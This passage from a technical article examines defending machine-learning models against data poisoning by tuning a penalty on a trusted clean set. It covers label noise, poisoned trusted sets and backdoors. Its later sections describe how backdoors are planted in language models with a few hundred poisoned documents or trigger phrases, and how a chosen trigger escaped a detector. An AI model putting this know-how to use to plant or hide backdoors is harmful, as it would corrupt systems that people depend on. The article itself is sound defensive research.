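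An attacker who does react can base each month's poison on the penalties that won in earlier months. There are then 20 possible models in the first month, 400 in the second, and 20¹² in the twelfth. Covering all of them raises ε to 0.20, though with 5,000 trusted examples it would be 0.063. The defender should keep each model's exact loss on the trusted set private, because publishing it would reveal much more than the winning penalty does. Collecting a new trusted set at each recalibration solves the problem completely.

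The tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues remain encouraging for defenders who cannot keep the trusted set secret, because the learned penalty reduced the error even though the attacker could read every trusted example. However, the tests covered only one attack strategy on three tasks, and they do not replace the lost guarantee.

### Training on the trusted set alone

A defender with clean data could also ignore the suspect data and train on the trusted set alone, so the poison would not affect the model's error. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compare the learned penalty only with other choices of penalty, and report no model trained on just the trusted examples. Their results therefore show that tuning the penalty on trusted data beats those other choices, but do not establish that it is the best simple use of that data.

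In the five-point example, the missing baseline of training only on the trusted points gives the correct weight of exactly 1 under all three attacks, including the two that no penalty can fully repair, because every trusted point is at (1, 1). The example is unrealistically easy because the trusted labels contain no noise and the model has only one weight.

With noise, the size of the model matters. For least squares with d weights and no penalty, training on n trusted examples adds about σ²d/(2n) to the expected loss, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is much larger than d. The attack at (1, −1) adds 0.08 to the loss of the model trained on poisoned data, and tuning cannot reduce that. If σ² is 1, a one-weight model trained only on trusted data would do better with 7 examples. A model with 785 weights would need roughly 5,000 to bring its added loss down to 0.08. The number of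 examples needed for training grows with the number of weights, while the number needed to choose a penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The same problem affects defenses that learn more than a penalty from their trusted data. Han and colleagues note that De-Pois, a poison detector, assumes by default that 20% of the training data is verified, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as this share drops to 0.5%, or 250 images.

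Training on the trusted set alone is most likely to work best when the task is easy, the poisoning is heavy and the trusted set is fairly large. Handwritten 0s and 8s are easy to tell apart, and 500 clean examples may well train a better classifier than 5,000 examples of which 35% are poisoned. The suspect data is more valuable on a harder task such as CIFAR-10, and when little or none of it is poisoned. A defender who always discarded it would lose accuracy even when there was no attack, as would one who always used a heavy fixed penalty.

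Unpoisoned pretrained networks also strengthen this baseline, because a simple classifier on good features needs few examples. In their 2020 study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a small network on 2,048 pretrained features of dog and fish photographs. With a very small penalty, its error reached 12% at 16.6% poison. With learned penalties, the error rose moderately and levelled off once poison reached about 10%. A linear classifier trained on the 171 trusted photographs might have beaten both, and would have taken seconds to try.

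Checking the baseline requires some care, because the defender cannot train on the trusted examples and then test on the same ones. Cross-validation solves this, and it is safe here because every part of the trusted set is clean:

1. Split the trusted set into five equal parts.
2. Set one part aside. Train a model on the other four, choosing its penalty by cross-validation within those four.
3. Using the same four parts, choose λ for the model trained on the suspect data.
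4. Measure the error of both models on the part set aside.
5. Repeat for each part and compare the average errors.

The models trained on the suspect data stay the same from one part to the next, so the defender trains only one for each penalty. The other models are small and quick to train. The comparison slightly understates the baseline's performance, because the baseline trains on only 400 of the 500 available examples in each round.

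If the attacker has read the trusted set, this test has the same weakness as the choice of λ. The attacker could add copies of trusted examples to the suspect data, which could make the models trained on that data look better than they are. The models trained only on trusted data would be unaffected.

### Which examples to include

The mix of trusted examples can matter as much as their number. Han and colleagues tested this with SAGE, which filters the training data instead of tuning a penalty. SAGE compares each training image with a small set of images that an inspector has verified as clean or poisoned, and removes the image if the poisoned examples carry at least half of the similarity-weighted vote. By default, the set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

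When Han and colleagues balanced the clean examples across classes, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images from a training set of 50,000. When they drew the examples at random, it wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200, even in cases where it found less of the poison. SAGE needed two verified poisoned images to find most of the poison with a balanced clean set, and about five to get comparable results with a random one. Han and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the clean examples across classes matters more than their number.

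A likely reason is that small random samples often miss a class. A random sample of 20 images from ten equally common classes has a 79% chance of missing at least one. SAGE then has no clean example of that class, and ordinary images from it may look closer to a verified poisoned image than to any of the clean ones.

A learned penalty does not compare images one by one, so a missing class would not cause the same mistake, but it would hide any damage to that class. Even a balanced set of 171 examples has only about 17 from each of ten classes. An attack that raised one class's error from 5% to 25% would add three or four errors and raise the overall error rate by only two percentage points. A defender who looks only at the average could miss it.

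A balanced trusted set may not be representative. If 1% of the files a detector will scan are malicious, 500 files drawn at random would include about five malicious ones, too few to measure how often the detector misses them. The defender can instead collect 250 malicious and 250 benign files, average the loss separately for each group, and add the two averages with weights of 0.01 for malicious files and 0.99 for benign ones. The weighted sum still estimates the loss the detector will have in use.

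## When the trusted set contains errors or is unrepresentative

Tuning λ on a trusted set assumes that the set is clean and representative. But annotators mislabel some examples, an attacker may poison the set, and the defender may collect it from a different population than the one the model will be used on. Random errors have little effect on the choice of λ, but a few errors chosen by an attacker can reverse it.

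Many other defenses run the same risk. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and called a clean holdout set "a standard assumption in the literature".

### Random label errors

Suppose there are two classes, and annotators flip each trusted label with probability r, whatever the example looks like. A model with true accuracy a agrees with the recorded label when both are right, which has probability (1 − r)a, or when both are wrong, which has probability r(1 − a). Its measured accuracy is therefore

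r + (1 − 2r)a.

| Label error rate r | Measured accuracy of a 90% model | Measured accuracy of a 95% model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 82% | 86% | 4 points |
| 0.2 | 74% | 77% | 3 points |
| 0.4 | 58% | 59% | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The better model stays ahead as long as r is below one half, but its lead shrinks to 1 − 2r times its original size. Detecting the smaller lead takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many trusted examples, or 2.8 times as many at r = 0.2 and 25 times at r = 0.4. Suppose the 90% model is wrong and the 95% model right on 6% of inputs, and the reverse is true on 1%. With 500 trusted examples, the defender would pick the worse model less than 1% of the time at r = 0.2, but about a fifth of the time at r = 0.4.

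Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general result for any number of classes. Write Tᵢⱼ for the probability that an example of class i ends up with the label j. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Once the true class is known, the recorded label does not depend on the input.
2. For every class, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one, so Tᵢᵢ > Tᵢⱼ.
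3. Some classifier available to the learner gets every clean example right.

Under these conditions, the perfect classifier also has the highest accuracy on noisy labels. The proof is short. On examples of class i, a classifier that answers j agrees with the recorded label with probability Tᵢⱼ. The correct answer i has the highest such probability, so any wrong answer lowers the measured accuracy. If ε is the overall share of wrong labels, the highest possible measured accuracy is 1 − ε, and

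1 − true accuracy ≤ (1 − ε − measured accuracy) / min(Tᵢᵢ − Tᵢⱼ),

where the minimum is over all pairs of different classes. A classifier close to the maximum on noisy labels must therefore be close to perfect on clean ones. In the two-class case the denominator is 1 − 2r and the two sides are equal.

These accuracies are averages over the whole population. Chen and colleagues add that with 1,000 noisy validation examples, the measured accuracy will overstate the population figure by at most 0.048 with 99% probability. They consider this good enough for choosing models. The bound is less reassuring when the labels are very noisy, because converting measured accuracy to true accuracy then divides the error by a small number. At r = 0.4, an error of 0.048 in measured accuracy corresponds to 0.24 in true accuracy.

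The theorem also doesn't cover how two mediocre models rank when there are more than two classes. Suppose annotators label 40% of the cats in a trusted set as dogs and make no other mistakes. One model calls 30% of cats dogs, and another calls 20% of cats birds. The first classifies 70% of cats correctly and the second 80%. But the first agrees with the recorded label on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cats, and the second on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. The worse model therefore scores higher on the trusted set, because it makes the same mistake as the annotators.

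Validation sets with wrong labels worked well in experiments by Chen and colleagues. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomly wrong and used 5,000 equally noisy examples to choose which stage of training to keep. The chosen network was 90.1% accurate on clean test images, compared with 74.2% for the network at the end of training. On Clothing1M, a million clothing images with real labeling errors, accuracy was 69.1% with 14,000 noisy validation examples and 69.0% with 14,000 clean ones. Stopping early limits how closely a model fits its training data, much as a penalty does, so these results suggest that a noisy trusted set may also work for tuning λ.

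### Noisy labels and the trusted loss

The theorem is about accuracy, but the learned penalty minimizes the trusted loss, which random errors do distort. Logistic regression's loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score y w·x. With the label flipped, it becomes log(1 + eᵐ), which is exactly m larger. Flipping labels with probability r therefore changes the expected loss to

clean loss + r × average m.

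The extra term is largest for models that are confidently right. Suppose one model scores 5 on every example and another scores 2. Their clean losses are 0.007 and 0.127, so the first is better. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the losses become 0.507 and 0.327, and the second looks better. The expected loss is then lowest at a score of log 9, or about 2.2, whereas with clean labels a higher score always lowers the loss.

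Random label errors push the defender toward too heavy a penalty. This may change only the model's confidence, but it could also change the predictions on a harder task such as CIFAR-10, where a heavy penalty reduces accuracy. A defender who searches a grid can avoid the problem by comparing error rates instead of losses. A defender who needs the loss and has a good estimate of r, the fraction of trusted labels that are wrong, can correct the loss by subtracting r/(1 − 2r) times the average score, computed with the recorded labels.

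### Errors that depend on the input

Real annotators make more mistakes on some inputs than on others, which violates the first condition. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* where this reversed the ranking of two image classifiers. They trained both on labels of which 40% were wrong, with the errors depending on the image, and validated them on labels with the same kind of noise. One classifier had first learned from unlabeled images. The other used co-teaching, in which two networks select likely clean examples for each other.

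| Classifier | Accuracy on noisy labels | Accuracy on clean labels | Expected on noisy labels if errors were uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 46.5% | 65.8% | 41.0% |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% | 43.3% |

The last column shows how often each classifier would agree with the noisy labels, given its clean accuracy, if the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine classes. Both classifiers agreed more often than that, and the self-supervised one exceeded its expected rate by more. It had probably learned more of the labeling errors during training, and repeating them raised its accuracy on the validation labels.

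This comparison covers only one pair of models, and a lead of 0.6 points is nearly a tie. Even so, a defender using those labels would have missed a true difference of 4.1 points. Uniform errors would have reduced that difference to 2.3 points, which would still have been visible.

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained networks on noisy labels and kept the stage of training with the highest accuracy on a noisy validation set. They compared its test accuracy with that of the stage that scored highest on the test set, and with the average over the last few stages. The table gives their results for training without any special method for handling noise.

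| Dataset and label errors | Best stage | Stage chosen on noisy labels | Last stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, 50% random | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Tissue slides, 50% image-dependent | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Tissue slides, 90% random | 13.4% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| Retinas, graded by community health workers | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Chest X-rays, labels extracted from reports | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

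At 50% noise, validating on noisy labels led to nearly the best stage, even when the errors depended on the image. The 90% row is little evidence about validation, because training had failed and no stage was worth choosing. The X-ray row is more worrying because choosing a stage with noisy labels did worse than no selection, and the same happened with three of the ten special methods. The labels came from software that reads radiology reports, and Ma and colleagues counted uncertain findings as negative, so many of the errors probably follow a pattern that a network can learn.

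*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses noisy validation data to tune every training label as a hyperparameter, rather than just one penalty. The method holds out a random part of the noisy training data, then adjusts the remaining labels until a linear model trained on them predicts the held-out labels well. It repeats this with new splits and uses the corrected labels to improve the network that supplies the linear model's features. On CIFAR-10 with 80% random label noise, the final classifier was 95.2% accurate. Even at that noise level, the correct label is more than twice as common as any single wrong one.

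The result depends on both good features and the validation step, so it doesn't isolate the value of noisy validation. It still shows that tuning on untrusted data can work when the errors are random. The procedure resembles cross-validation on the training set, which is unsafe against poisoning, but it works here because no attacker chose the errors.

### Poison in the trusted set

An attacker who can alter the trusted set can choose both the examples and their labels, so the errors no longer depend only on the true class. The ranking theorem then gives no protection, no matter how few errors there are.

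On 500 trusted examples, the 95% model from the earlier example is right and the 90% model wrong on about 30, while the reverse is true on about 5. If an attacker flips the labels on 13 of those 30, the worse model is scored as correct on them instead of the better one, and it leads by 18 to 17. Those 13 labels are 2.6% of the set. Random errors at the same rate would have shrunk the better model's lead by only about 5%.

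The attacker can do this without knowing the models' predictions. Putting the same kind of poison in both sets may be enough, because a weakly penalized model fits the poison best and so predicts the poisoned trusted examples best. In the five-point example, suppose the attacker has added (1, 6) to the training set and the trusted set has ten points. If all ten are at (1, 1), the best penalty weight is 5, as before. If one is at (1, 6) instead, the best penalty weight falls to 1.67 and the fitted weight rises from 1 to 1.5. If two are at (1, 6), the trusted average is 2, so the best penalty weight is 0 and the attack has its full effect.

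The attacker can also make the defender regularize too much. If nine trusted points are at (1, 1) and the tenth is at (1, −9), their labels average zero, and the defender raises the penalty until the model is useless. Limiting how much any one example can add to the trusted loss would make this harder.

Zeng and colleagues measured how contamination affects five other defenses that rely on a clean set.

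| Defense | Bad examples in the clean set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set | No defense or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poison found | 99.95% | 3.1% | 50% |
| MNTD, finds backdoored networks | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (AUC) | 99.9% | 62.8% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
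| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net, reweights training examples | 20 of 100 | Test accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

The first four defenses were tested against a backdoor attack, and contamination of 3% or less removes most of their benefit. MW-Net was tested against randomly flipped labels, and it keeps more than half of its improvement over no defense even with a fifth of its clean set mislabeled. It is the closest of the five to a learned penalty, because its settings are tuned according to their effect on the loss over the clean set.

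A learned penalty should be less fragile than the first four, because an attacker who reaches only the trusted set can influence the model only through λ, by making the penalty too weak or too strong. The danger is greater when the attacker has also poisoned the training set, since a penalty that is too weak lets the poisoned examples affect the model more. These are inferences from how the method works, and they would be easy to test with a partly poisoned trusted set.

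Newer detectors may be vulnerable too. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 clean reference images per class by default. It tries to reconstruct each suspect image's features from a mixture of the reference images of the same class, then looks for features the mixture cannot reproduce. A poisoned reference image could supply those features, and other images with the same poison would then look normal.

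### Inspecting and sifting the data

Careful manual inspection can keep poison out of the trusted set, but only for some attacks. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from three data-labeling companies to inspect small CIFAR-10 images. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and gave each set to three people. The inspectors caught 91.7% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only labels and about 89% when it changed both image and label, but they missed more than 86% when it changed only the image. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images.

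Suppose a defender draws 500 examples from data with 10% poison and keeps those that pass inspection. At these rates, about 4 of the 413 kept would be poisoned (1%) after a label-flipping attack. After an attack that changed only the images, about 43 of the 452 kept would be poisoned (9.5%), so inspection would have barely reduced the share of poison. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and people might catch more poison in larger ones.

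Zeng and colleagues' method, META-SIFT, automates the search for clean examples. It searches for a split of the data such that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. If most of the data are clean and the poison does not fit with them, the poison should end up in the part on which the model does badly. The examples it selected were all clean under a wide range of attacks.

This kind of selection favors examples that are easy to fit, so the trusted set may contain too few unusual or borderline cases. A heavy penalty does most of its harm on those cases, so a defender who tunes the penalty without them could choose a λ that is too large.

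### A trusted set from a different population

A company may be able to vouch only for the sensors in its own buildings, while its model has to work on sensors everywhere. The trusted set can then be misleading even if all its labels are correct.

A difference between the trusted population and the one the model will serve matters only if it changes the best penalty weight, λ. In the five-point example, moving every trusted point from (1, 1) to (2, 2) multiplies the trusted loss by four, but the best λ under the (1, 6) attack stays at 5 because the correct model weight is still 1. If the model will serve a population in which the correct weight is 1.5, the best λ is 1.67, but tuning on trusted points at (1, 1) will still give 5, however many there are.

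In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested this on unpoisoned biological data. In each run, they trained 48 small networks with different learning rates, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), widths and depths. They then ranked the networks on validation data and on data like those the model would be used on, and compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

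On tasks that predict properties of molecules, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77. It was still 0.72 on one of these tasks where the validation molecules resembled the training molecules but the deployment molecules had new core structures. The correlation was −0.10 on a protein task called Hydrophobic Core, where the training and validation proteins all came from the less fit half of the data and the deployment proteins were all fitter than any of those.

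On that task, the network with the lowest validation loss had a median squared error of 22.9 in deployment. Picking a network at random gave 23.0, and the best of the 48 networks reached 20.6. The best network typically had twice the learning rate, four times the width and 0.22 less dropout than the one with the lowest validation loss. Its weight decay was also lower, but only by about 0.00005, in a search that covered values up to 0.01.

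The study is only indirect evidence about penalties, because weight decay barely differed and the clear differences were in other settings. But dropout is also a form of regularization, and tuning on the validation set produced too much of it, so a learned penalty could plausibly be too strong as well. Elsewhere, a model that has to extrapolate may need a weaker penalty than the one learned from the trusted data, while a model that will face noisier inputs may need a stronger one.

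Running more search trials does not help when the wrong model scores best on the trusted set. Nagarsekar and colleagues found that increasing an automated search from 8 to 48 trials improved deployment results on tasks where the validation and deployment rankings agreed, but not on Hydrophobic Core. They also found that adding measures of each trained network's internal geometry to the validation loss made model selection on that task worse.

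A mismatch also makes some attacks harder to detect. If the trusted sensors are all indoors, poison that affects only outdoor readings will hardly change the trusted loss, so the defender will see no reason to raise λ.

### Checks before tuning

The defender can start by having independent annotators relabel a random sample of the trusted set. If they disagree with 5 labels out of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. Random errors at that rate would still preserve more than three-quarters of the difference in accuracy between two binary classifiers. The pattern of errors matters more than the rate, and mistakes concentrated in one class, source or kind of image are a reason to distrust how the trusted set ranks classifiers.

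Checking the most suspicious labels first makes it more efficient to find and fix errors. Bernhardt and colleagues rank examples by how strongly a model's prediction disagrees with the recorded label, and give lower priority to images that the model's predictions suggest are ambiguous. Random relabeling needed 2.5 to 3 times as many new annotations to make 90% of the labels correct. The ranking model should not be trained on the suspect data, because poison there could make bad labels look right.

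Counting how few wrong labels could have decided the choice of λ is also useful. If the model trained with the selected λ makes 10 errors on the trusted set and one trained with a very different λ makes 16, three wrong labels could account for the whole difference. If the second model makes 60 errors, it would take 25. The defender already has the predictions needed for this count, and can compare it with the number of wrong labels that inspection might have missed.

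When the trusted examples come from several suppliers, the defender can choose λ separately on each supplier's examples. If one supplier's examples favor a much weaker penalty than the others' do, those examples may be poisoned, or they may come from a population that the other suppliers do not cover. The defender should find out which before pooling the data.

To check whether the trusted set is representative, the defender can collect some unlabeled inputs from actual use and train a simple classifier to tell them apart from the trusted ones. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out examples, the two populations differ, though perhaps in a way that doesn't affect the choice of λ. Labeling a modest number of the new inputs would show whether the candidate values of λ rank the same way on them as on the trusted set.

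When a model will have to work outside the range of all available data, the defender has no trusted examples like the inputs it will face. The defender can simulate this by holding out the most extreme trusted examples, choosing the regularization strength λ that performs best on the rest, and checking whether it also does well on the held-out examples. On Hydrophobic Core, the defender would hold out the known proteins with the highest fitness.

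## Backdoors that leave the trusted loss unchanged

The trusted examples don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so the trusted loss stays low and the defender has no reason to raise λ. If a heavier penalty would weaken the backdoor but slightly reduce accuracy on clean inputs, tuning on the trusted set selects the lighter penalty and keeps the backdoor.

### A trigger in the five-point example

Suppose the model has a second input, z, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. (The numbers are again an illustration, not an experiment.) The model's output is wx + vz, and training minimizes

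½Σ(error)² + ½e^λ(w² + v²).

The four clean points have x = 1, z = 0 and y = 1. The attacker adds one point with x = 1, z = 1 and y = −1. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

(5 + e^λ)w + v = 3

w + (1 + e^λ)v = −1.

With no penalty, the model fits all five points exactly with w = 1 and v = −2. A clean input gives 1, and adding the trigger flips the output to −1.

| Penalty weight | w (output on a clean input) | v | Output with the trigger | Trusted loss |
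|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | −0.82 | −0.18 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The penalty weakens the backdoor. At a penalty weight of 2, the trigger no longer makes the output negative, but clean outputs fall to half their correct value. However, the trusted points all have z = 0, so the trusted loss is ½(1 − w)², which does not depend on v. Every increase in the penalty lowers w and raises the trusted loss, so the defender sets the penalty to zero and the backdoor stays at full strength.

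Without the trigger, this poisoned point would be the same as the earlier (1, −1) attack, which lowered w and raised the trusted loss. The trigger lets the model fit the false label without changing w, so the attack cannot be detected on clean data. Separate penalties for w and v would not help, because penalizing v alone makes w fit part of the false label, which again raises the trusted loss.

A defender who knew the trigger could add it to half of the trusted examples and keep their correct label of 1. The best penalty weight would then rise from 0 to about 3. The repair would be poor, because the model would output 0.42 on clean inputs and 0.06 on triggered ones, when both should be 1. The defender would do better to search the training data for the trigger and delete the examples that contain it.

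The trade-off looks harsh here partly because a fifth of the data is poisoned. With 1,000 clean points and one poisoned point, a penalty weight of 20 leaves clean outputs at 0.98 and raises the triggered output from −1 to 0.88. That would be a very good trade-off, but minimizing the trusted loss still selects no penalty, because clean outputs of 1 give a lower loss than outputs of 0.98. The trade-off is worse in real tasks, where some useful features appear in only a few examples and a penalty suppresses them along with the trigger.

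### What different penalties do to a backdoor

A heavier weight penalty does not necessarily weaken a backdoor, even if the defender accepts lower accuracy. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, found that stronger ridge regularization tended to make the backdoor more effective in the conditions they considered realistic.

They analyzed ridge regression on random data. The features are independent Gaussian noise, and the labels, half +1 and half −1, are unrelated to them. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to a fraction θ of the examples, all labeled −1, and changes their labels to +1. Efficacy is the probability that the model's output exceeds zero on a new input with the pattern. Because the labels are random, an unpoisoned model has an efficacy of 0.5.

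The output on a triggered input follows a normal distribution, so the backdoor's efficacy depends only on the ratio of the output's mean to its standard deviation. The mean comes from what the model has learned about the trigger, and the standard deviation comes mostly from the weights it has fitted to random labels. A penalty shrinks both, but ridge regression shrinks the weights less along directions in which the data vary more. The poisoned examples add variation along the trigger's direction, so the weights shrink least along it.

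Suppose the trigger's direction has a mean square of 2 and every other direction has 1, with many more examples than features. Adding a penalty with weight 1 to the average squared error multiplies the trigger's part of the weights by 2/3 and the rest by 1/2. If the mean and standard deviation were both 0.1 before, they become about 0.067 and 0.05. The trigger moves the output less, but efficacy rises from 84% to 91% because the standard deviation shrinks more than the mean.

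The five-point example behaves differently because x predicts the label and only one point contains the trigger. A penalty weight of 2 cuts v to a quarter of its size but w only to half, so the clean signal becomes stronger relative to the trigger. Granziol and Flynn's model has no clean signal. They also note that the relation between regularization and efficacy is not always monotonic, and that it appeared when they set θ near 1% and used about 77 examples per feature, as in MNIST.

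Their experiments with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 pointed the same way. At ordinary learning rates and low levels of poison, lower weight decay reduced the attack's success. The learning rate itself mattered a great deal, and its effect shows how tuning on clean data can go wrong:

| Poisoned fraction | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 84.9% | 2.4% |
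| 0.1% | 0.03 | 88.9% | 77.2% |
| 0.3% | 0.01 | 84.6% | 70.5% |
| 0.3% | 0.03 | 89.0% | 90.2% |

A defender who compared these two learning rates by their performance on clean images would always choose the higher one. At 0.1% poison, the attack succeeds at that rate but fails at the lower one.

The gradient penalty in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, a later paper by Granziol alone, did reduce the attack's success. It adds

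(κ/2) × the average of ‖∇ₓL‖²

to the training loss, where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A trigger is a small change to the input that changes the output a lot. Penalizing steepness in the input works directly against this, while weight decay does so only indirectly. The two penalties coincide in linear regression, where the gradient penalty amounts to a larger ridge penalty.

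The theory also uses a different measure. It considers m nearly identical poisoned points among n training examples, in a kernel model (one that predicts from the similarity between inputs). The poison shifts the output on a triggered input by an amount proportional to

m / (nr + km),

where r is the ridge penalty weight per example and k measures the poisoned point's similarity to itself. A larger r always makes this shift smaller. That is compatible with Granziol and Flynn's result, because a smaller shift can still carry more outputs across the decision boundary if the model's other responses have shrunk further.

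The image experiments put a price on the gradient penalty. With 2% of the training images poisoned, and random cropping and flipping during training, the results were:

| Penalty strength κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
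| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Training for longer restored accuracy but also much of the backdoor. The strongest penalty after 450 epochs gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as the middle one after 90, so the extra training had mostly the same effect as weakening the penalty. The trade-off did improve somewhat, since at an attack success of 82% the longer run was 1.4 points more accurate.

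The paper calls the trade-off unavoidable, but its proof doesn't establish this. The theorem shows only that the gradient penalty makes a kernel model fit its training data less closely. Such a model can still predict new data better, as small networks with a learned penalty did in the tests on clean images. The experiments are stronger evidence for the trade-off, since every increase in κ lowered test performance. A defender who tuned κ on trusted images would therefore choose the weakest penalty, which in this table left the attack working more than 80% of the time.

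### Backdoors in language models

A backdoor can also take up a tiny share of the training data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models of several sizes for their main experiment and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, and the models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger.

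The 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%, compared with 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. A defender who set the penalty according to the poisoning fraction would have treated these as very different attacks, though they worked about equally well.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The poisoned models kept writing in English when the prompt contained no trigger or only a similar-looking phrase. So a defender who added guessed triggers to the trusted set would probably learn nothing from a guess that was close but wrong. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been spread through the data. A developer who tested the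 model only on clean text could not have told when the backdoor was gone.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, and the models still refused when the trigger was absent. Anthropic limits the pretraining result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and it may not carry over to more complicated behavior.

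The model with w and v gives some idea of why a count can matter more than a percentage. With N clean points and m poisoned ones, the penalty weight that just stops the trigger from making the output negative is

mN / (N − 2m),

provided that N is more than twice m. When N is much larger than m, this is about m, whether there are a thousand clean points or a billion. A penalty of fixed weight can then resist only a fixed number of poisoned points. If the developer instead adds the penalty to the average loss, its total weight grows with the dataset, and the attacker needs a fixed percentage.

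Language models differ greatly from this example, and the researchers suggest other reasons. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. The attack also seems to work only after a certain number of training steps that include poison. The experiments varied the amount and arrangement of the poison, and they do not show whether a different weight decay would have stopped the attack.

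### Tuning on planted backdoors

When trusted examples contain no trigger, a defender can create some that do. Two detectors from 2026 do this by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and tuning the detector's settings to find that backdoor.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who has a few clean examples and a language model that classifies text, but no training data. The detector looks for a phrase that makes the model give one particular answer whatever the text. This is difficult because ordinary words can do this too. For example, "magnificent" pushes a film review toward "positive" even in a clean model.

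The detector measures how a candidate phrase moves the model's internal representation of a text, and lowers the phrase's score if the movement points toward genuine examples of the target class. In a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the word "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens by its effect on the answer alone, and second after this correction.

The backdoor in that model also had little effect on clean accuracy. The attack worked on every test review, but clean accuracy was still 90.9%, compared with 92% for a model trained without poison. With 500 trusted reviews, the standard error at that accuracy is about 1.3 points, so the defender could not have detected the difference even with a clean model for comparison.

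The detector has two main settings: the layer at which it measures the representation and the weight it gives to the correction. Clean examples alone can't show which values find backdoors, so Li and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune ten copies of the suspect model on random subsets of the clean examples.
2. Fine-tune ten more copies with a planted backdoor, using the meaningless trigger "nb cf" and a randomly chosen target class.
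3. Choose the layer where the planted trigger's effect points most clearly away from genuine examples of the target class.
4. Run the detector on all 20 copies with a range of weights. Choose the weight that finds the most planted backdoors while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of the copies without one.

On a two-class sentiment task with a small model, the more thorough of the two search methods detected at least nine of ten backdoored models in each of eight settings and flagged none of the ten clean models. Without the correction, the same search did not correctly identify any of the backdoors and flagged all ten clean models.

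In a second study, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the approach against a backdoor that makes summaries too long. With the trigger, models wrote accurate summaries that were six to seven times as long as usual on one dataset, which raises the user's bill. Without it, their summaries were between 5% shorter and 12% longer than a clean model's. The researchers note that a defender's clean samples "contain no clue about a possible backdoor trigger".

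This time the researchers made five copies of each kind and also used them to choose the alarm threshold. The detector found at least eight of ten poisoned models in every setting, but it also flagged 13 of 80 clean ones. A false-alarm rate that high is hard to rule out with five copies, because even if none of them sets off an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%.

Tuning takes about four-fifths of the computation, by the study's estimate. For an eight-billion-parameter model, tuning and searching for a three-token trigger would together take roughly 52 to 74 hours on one A100 GPU, though the work is easy to split across several.

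A defender who plants backdoors no longer has to assume that the attack raises the trusted loss, but must assume that the real backdoor resembles the planted one. An attacker can try to choose one that doesn't. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for positive reviews, their classifier detector found none of ten poisoned models, because the correction marks down such words. But this trigger also made the backdoor harder to hide. Other words of praise set it off too, with a median success of 42%, and a filter for out-of-place words removed the trigger.

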